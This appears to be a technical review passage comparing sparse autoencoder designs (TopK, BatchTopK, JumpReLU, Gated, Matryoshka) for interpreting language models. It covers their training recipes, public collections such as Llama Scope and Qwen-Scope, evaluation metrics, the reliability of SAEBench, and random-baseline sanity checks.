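Gao and colleagues describe TopK as the best method overall, but in a figure caption about autoencoders with 32,768 latents, they call it "comparable to Gated" in reconstruction error at a given L0. Their overall judgment probably also takes into account downstream loss, which measures how much worse the language model predicts text from the rebuilt vectors. TopK beat all the alternatives on that measure on GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents. One alternative was ProLU, which has the same activation function as JumpReLU but a different approximate gradient, so its poor result isn't evidence against DeepMind's later JumpReLU method.

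*SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, an Alignment Forum post, also reports evidence for TopK. It tests how well researchers can steer a language model by editing latents, on a task where the model must end a sentence with the right name. Gated autoencoders beat the L1 baseline throughout, and TopK, added to the comparison in June 2024, beat Gated in most of the tests.

In its June 2024 update, Anthropic compared TopK and Gated autoencoders with standard ones. It asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers found TopK and Gated latents similarly interpretable. TopK had more latents that fire very often, and these were harder to interpret when L0 was high.

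In the largest comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, using 8 billion tokens for each. They covered three places in each of three layers. At a given L0, JumpReLU had consistently lower downstream loss than Gated, and equal or slightly lower loss than TopK.

Five people also judged whether latents mostly captured one thing. Each person rated one latent from each of 81 autoencoders, 405 ratings in total, and the three methods scored about the same. With only 135 ratings per method, the study was too small to detect a difference of a few percentage points. In an automated test, the language model Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's values. Average scores differed slightly between methods, but scores varied far more among latents of the same method.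 The team calls JumpReLU a "mild improvement", partly because it takes less compute to train.

Bussmann's team tested BatchTopK on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with k set to 16, 32 and 64 and 1 billion tokens per run. BatchTopK generally beat TopK on both reconstruction error and downstream loss. It also beat JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 small. On Gemma, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every k, but lower downstream loss only at k = 16. The team did not test interpretability.

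In their papers, OpenAI, DeepMind and Bussmann's team each report that their own method beat or roughly matched the alternatives. They trained the competing autoencoders themselves and may have tuned them less carefully, so small differences are weak evidence.

Later results suggest the differences are small. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), TopK explained 68.1% of the variance and BatchTopK 68.0% on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, with about 32,000 latents and k = 32. JumpReLU explained 76.3%, but with about 100 active latents per token, so its figure is not comparable.

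*SynthSAEBench* offers a cleaner comparison of BatchTopK and JumpReLU because its artificial data have 16,384 known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random starting points for each. They scored each latent on how well its firing matched the presence of the closest true feature. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored nearly the same at L0 values of 20 and 25, and were very close on reconstruction and on how well their directions matched the true ones. Real activation vectors may be less orderly than the artificial data. The researchers had to retune JumpReLU's starting threshold and window width for the artificial data, two settings that BatchTopK doesn't have.

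### Setting L0 in advance

Researchers cannot choose L0 directly with JumpReLU, which Bussmann and colleagues call a major drawback. To get an L0 near 16, they needed a penalty of 0.004 on GPT-2 small and 0.02 on Gemma 2 2B. Gated autoencoders have the same problem. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), tuning them towards an L0 of 64 on eight language models took coefficients from 1 to about 22, and their L0 values still ranged from about 46 to 71.

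For JumpReLU, DeepMind's paper already contained a solution, which replaces the usual penalty with one on the distance from a target:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|z\|_0}{L_0^{\mathrm{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

With a target of 50, the penalty is the same for an L0 of 40 as for an L0 of 60. Using $\lambda = 1$ on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got L0 values close to their targets, with about the same reconstruction quality as before. If the penalty applies to each token separately, as in this formula, it also discourages variation in L0 between tokens. Applying it to the batch average would avoid this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains JumpReLU with L0 targets of 80 and 160, and BatchTopK with the same values of k.

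Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead use an automatic controller that tracks a running average of L0 during training. It raises the penalty coefficient when the average is above the target and lowers it when below. Bussmann's objection therefore applies to JumpReLU's original loss, not to the activation function, though setting k is still simpler.

### Very frequent latents, dead latents and cost

In DeepMind's tests, TopK and JumpReLU had more latents than Gated that were active on over 10% of tokens, and JumpReLU had no more of them than TopK. These latents tend to be harder to interpret. They never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 78 latents, but that many would account for about eight or more of the active latents on an average token. With a cut-off of 1% of tokens, Gated no longer had an advantage, and at higher L0 it had considerably more latents above the cut-off than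 JumpReLU.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues expect that changing JumpReLU's loss could reduce the number of latents that activate very often, but they see no obvious way to do this for TopK. They say the change might also eliminate JumpReLU's reconstruction advantage over Gated. That would mean Gated reconstructs worse because it has few such latents.

JumpReLU and TopK both had few dead latents, though TopK needed the AuxK auxiliary loss and JumpReLU used none. The original Gated method left around 40% of latents dead at layer 20, even with resampling. Switching to Anthropic's length-weighted L1 penalty made resampling unnecessary.

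TopK also has to find the largest pre-activations on every token, which requires a partial sort. DeepMind used an approximate algorithm that was much faster and gave similar results. BatchTopK searches the whole batch at once, which in Bussmann's Gemma runs meant 67 million values per training step (4,096 tokens times 16,384 latents). JumpReLU only compares each value with a threshold, and BatchTopK does the same after training.

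### The training recipe matters too

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents that respond to a single word and its variants. They removed a latent's contribution and measured how far its word fell in the language model's ranking of possible outputs. A larger fall means the model depends more on that latent.

The first comparison was between public BatchTopK autoencoders and Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders, on 627 pairs of latents matched by word. Removing the BatchTopK latents did more damage, though the effect was small (a correlation of 0.12). The second comparison used a TopK and a JumpReLU autoencoder from the same source, both with 18,432 latents and trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Here removing the JumpReLU latents did more damage, with an effect of 0.20.

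If the activation function explained the first result, the second should have agreed with it. Cho's team conclude that the remaining possible explanations are differences in training data, dictionary size and other parts of the recipe. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the second comparison covers only 142 cases from one layer, has a p-value of 0.036, and uses TopK instead of BatchTopK.

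They also counted single-word latents in autoencoders trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for the benchmark SAEBench. The share was between 0.92% and 0.99% for ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but only 0.38% for Gated.

BatchTopK is a reasonable default, because it sets the average L0 directly and no rival has consistently beaten it. The other methods suit more specific needs:

| Situation | Choice | Reason |
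|---|---|---|
| No special requirements | BatchTopK | Direct control of the average L0, and more latents for tokens that need them |
| Every token must have the same number of active latents | TopK | Exact control, and nearly the same reconstruction |
| Sorting slows training, or latents need their own thresholds | JumpReLU with a target L0 | No sorting and no auxiliary loss, but more settings to tune |
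| Very frequent latents would interfere with the analysis | Gated with the weighted L1 penalty | Fewest latents active on over 10% of tokens, at some cost in reconstruction |
| Results must be comparable with an existing collection | The collection's method and full training recipe | Changing the recipe may alter the results as much as changing the activation function |

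## Who uses TopK and how to test what it finds

### Collections built on TopK

Training autoencoders for every layer of a large model is expensive, so many researchers use collections that others have published. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 TopK autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The autoencoders cover four places in each of the model's 32 layers, and each has about 32,000 or 128,000 latents. The team kept the TopK rule and, for most of the collection, tied initialization, but changed how latents are selected, the schedule for k and the activation function used after training.

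The Llama Scope team let the lengths of the decoder columns vary, whereas OpenAI resets them all to 1. The team multiplied each latent's value by the length of its column, then picked the k latents with the largest products. Suppose one latent has a value of 3 and a column of length 0.5, and another has a value of 2 and a column of length 1. With k = 1, plain TopK would keep the first because its value is larger, but Llama Scope keeps the second because it contributes 2 to the rebuilt vector and the first contributes only 1.5. After training, the team rescaled all columns to length 1 and adjusted the encoder to match.

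They also lowered k gradually over the first 10% of training, starting from the length of the activation vector (4,096). With a fixed k, some latents had not fired until halfway through training. Dead latents were rarely a problem, perhaps because the team's largest dictionaries were less than a hundredth the size of OpenAI's largest, so the team used no auxiliary loss.

Finally, they converted the trained autoencoders to JumpReLU, with a fixed threshold set so that an average of k latents fire per token. With an L0 of about 50, these autoencoders matched or beat ReLU autoencoders with an L0 of about 150 on explained variance and downstream loss.

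*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, stays closer to OpenAI's method. It covers every layer of seven Qwen models, with k set to 50 or 100 and an auxiliary loss at OpenAI's weight of 1/32. Almost all of the autoencoders ended training with a negligible number of dead latents. The Qwen team left out the very long vectors at the start of a passage, which OpenAI had rescaled. In one demonstration, a Qwen3 model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team found a strongly active latent for Chinese text, and suppressing it kept the answer in English.

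Smaller projects often use a ready-made training library. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on two Qwen3 models with sparsify, a library from the research group EleutherAI. The researchers tuned nothing for each model except the choice of layers. They used k = 192, well above the values in the two collections.

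Another group at Alibaba chose JumpReLU for the versions of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepMind's finding that JumpReLU slightly outperforms Gated and TopK, and the good results of DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. The group used DeepMind's target-L0 penalty, with targets of 80 and 160. The paper's comparison of public collections also lists JumpReLU for Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope. The group did not report testing JumpReLU against TopK on Qwen3, so its choice adds no new evidence about which is better.

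### Matryoshka BatchTopK

Matryoshka BatchTopK, which Bussmann and several colleagues developed after BatchTopK, changes what the dictionary has to do in order to address absorption, a problem that affects general concepts with more specific cases. Suppose a text about something red contains two features of strength 1, "color" and "red", whose directions are at right angles. An autoencoder could use one latent for each. It could also represent both with a single latent by learning a combined direction for "color and red" and letting the "color" latent fire on every color except red. The reconstruction is just as good, but anyone who relies on the "color" latent will miss red things without knowing it.

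A Matryoshka autoencoder nests several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest contains only the first latents in the list, the next contains those and some more, and the largest contains all of them. Training adds up the reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of dictionary sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the vector rebuilt from the first $m$ latents alone.

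Suppose the "color" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "red" latent is not. On a red thing, the small dictionary leaves a squared error of 1 if the "color" latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Training therefore pushes the "color" latent to fire on red things too, and the "red" latent only has to add "red". The drawback is that the full dictionary's reconstruction is somewhat worse, because the early latents have to work in several dictionaries at once.

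### OpenAI's four measures

Reconstruction error does not measure whether latents are useful. An autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary and k = 1 could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each one its own latent, but researchers would learn nothing from those latents. Gao and colleagues therefore proposed four other measures.

**Downstream loss** measures how much the language model's predictions worsen when it runs on the autoencoder's rebuilt vectors. Researchers often report it as a percentage called loss recovered, where 0% means the predictions are as bad as when the activation vector is set to zero and 100% means they are no worse than normal. OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder for GPT-4 scores 98.2%, but the team also found that GPT-4 running on the rebuilt vectors predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

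Both figures measure the same damage. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and setting the vectors to zero raises it to 12.0. Recovering 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18. That increase looks small next to 12.0, but language models improve slowly with compute, so reducing the loss from 2.18 to 2.0 could take ten times as much training. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any autoencoder looks good by comparison. Gao's team consider the compute figure more natural for this reason.

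**Probe loss** tests whether the autoencoder has found features that people expect, such as sentiment or the language of a text. The team assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each one, they trained a simple classifier on every latent separately and kept the best result:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) - (1-y)\log\left(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)\right)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the correct label (0 or 1), $z_i$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$, and $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. TopK generally did better than ReLU, and both did much better than single entries of the activation vector. The test takes little compute, but it is noisy and can only find features that someone thought to look for.

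**Explainability** is how well a simple description predicts when a latent fires, and it depends on both recall and precision. Recall is the share of the latent's activations that the description predicts, and precision is the share of the description's predictions that are right. An earlier OpenAI study found a neuron that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" has high recall because it covers every case, but low precision because it also predicts activity in "stop the car".

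Checking precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so the team used Neuron to Graph, an automatic method that takes a passage on which a latent fires and finds the shortest ending that still activates it. The method then tests which tokens can be replaced without switching the latent off, and builds a description from the patterns it finds. Descriptions of TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of descriptions of ReLU latents, with slightly lower precision. The method only captures simple token patterns, so a low score may mean that a latent represents something more abstract.

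**Ablation sparsity** measures how many predictions change when a single latent is removed. The team recorded the change in the score of every possible token at the current position and later ones. If $\delta$ is the list of these $N$ changes, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)^2$$

If removing a latent changes 50 scores by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged, the squared ratio is 50. On GPT-2 small, removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the scores, compared with 60% for removing one entry of the activation vector. This supports the idea that latents have specific effects, although 10% of the vocabulary is still thousands of tokens.

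All four measures generally improved as the dictionary grew. Raising k improved probe loss and ablation sparsity but made latents harder to explain with token patterns.

### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs (ReLU, p-annealing, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK) on eight metrics. The autoencoders had 4,000 to 65,000 latents and were trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The last column of the table covers the largest ones trained on Gemma, at L0 values from 40 to 200.

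| Metric | What it measures | Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the rebuilt vectors | No |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict when a latent fires from a short description | No |
| Sparse probing | How well one latent, or a few, can detect a labeled concept | Yes |
| Absorption | How often a general latent fails to fire because specific ones have taken over its role | Yes |
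| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leave related facts alone | Yes |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects | No |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | Yes |

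BatchTopK reconstructed best at L0 values below 100, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first five were nearly equal. In an online summary, Karvonen and colleagues write that TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU and p-annealing were often hard to tell apart on the benchmark's metrics. TopK's better reconstruction therefore did not lead to clearly better latents.

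Matryoshka's lead grew with dictionary size. As dictionaries grew, the other designs showed more absorption, and most also had lower SCR scores. Matryoshka had no SCR advantage on Pythia-160M, which the team attributes to the fact that the smaller model represents the tested concepts less well.

### The audit of SAEBench

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether benchmark scores track autoencoder quality. He repeated the tests on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, followed scores over the course of training, and compared them with the ground truth on synthetic data. SCR and TPP, two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka scores highest, failed several of these checks.

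Repeated runs of TPP with 50 latents removed gave an average score of 0.094, but one run per autoencoder can reliably distinguish two autoencoders only if their scores differ by at least 0.083. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training, so an autoencoder that had barely begun training scored higher than a fully trained one.

The artificial data allowed a stricter test, because Chanin could build a perfect autoencoder that contained the true features. With ten latents removed, this autoencoder scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones, though SCR scores still had a correlation of 0.65 with how well the learned directions matched the true ones. With 500 latents removed, the correlation was −0.64, meaning that better autoencoders tended to score worse. With ten latents removed, TPP's correlation was about zero.

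*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar pattern on Qwen3-8B. One BatchTopK autoencoder was trained on a random sample of 5 million examples and another on 500 million, and the two had nearly the same L0. The one trained on less data had higher SCR (0.28 against 0.18), higher TPP (0.30 against 0.25) and less absorption, but slightly worse loss recovered and interpretability.

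Absorption scores, which Chanin did not audit, also call for caution. In the first version of SAEBench, ReLU autoencoders had relatively little absorption. After Karvonen's team improved their training, ReLU had the most of any design, and the team believes dead latents had made the earlier scores look good. Matryoshka's low absorption is more credible, since the other designs had the same amount of training data and Matryoshka's loss directly discourages absorption.

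The remaining two metrics that favor Matryoshka are RAVEL and sparse probing. RAVEL's main score was stable across seeds, but Chanin could not check it against ground truth because it needs a real language model. Sparse probing tracked the ground truth reasonably well. Its most reliable version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five, and a difference of 0.01 between two autoencoders is meaningful. Even sae-probes did not reliably separate close variants of one design. When Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each, several of the benchmark's metrics ranked a different variant first for each seed. A small improvement from a single training run is therefore weak evidence for a new method.

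### Random baselines

A high score means little if an autoencoder that has learned almost nothing can match it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three kinds of restricted autoencoder for comparison:

- **Frozen decoder:** the dictionary directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
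- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when each latent fires stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

They report that these baselines nearly match full training on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The detailed results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 160, are less uniform:

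| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches full training on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing. Across two language models and three layers, full training beat the frozen versions by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on editing.

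The baselines are also less random than they sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have turned by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder can still learn in both decoder baselines. The frozen encoder is the stricter test for these two metrics, and it did worse: only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the fully trained autoencoder's average score was 0.90.

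Still, the gaps are small on the metrics researchers use to argue that latents are meaningful. Guessing would score 0.50 on probing, so the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the trained autoencoder's gain over guessing without learning any directions. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance. The team recommends training all three baselines alongside any new design, using the same data and several random seeds, and comparing the gap on each metric separately.

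Korznikov's team also tested four designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, even though all four explained about 71% of the variance. On real activation vectors, however, the frozen baselines came about as close to TopK as to the other designs. The team concludes that TopK's advantage was a product of the simplified data.

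### Reading neurons directly

In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's Fellows program argued that people can interpret neurons directly, which would remove much of the reason for training a dictionary. The tests above do not settle this, because OpenAI and SAEBench compared latents with single entries of the residual stream, not with neurons. Neurons have the advantage of being fixed parts of the model, whereas a dictionary can change from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025, according to Chanin, that only about 30% of latents recurred when they trained the same autoencoder from different random starting points. Evidence from October 2026 that larger autoencoders recover stable features would weaken this objection to dictionaries, but stability alone would not make latents easier to understand than neurons.
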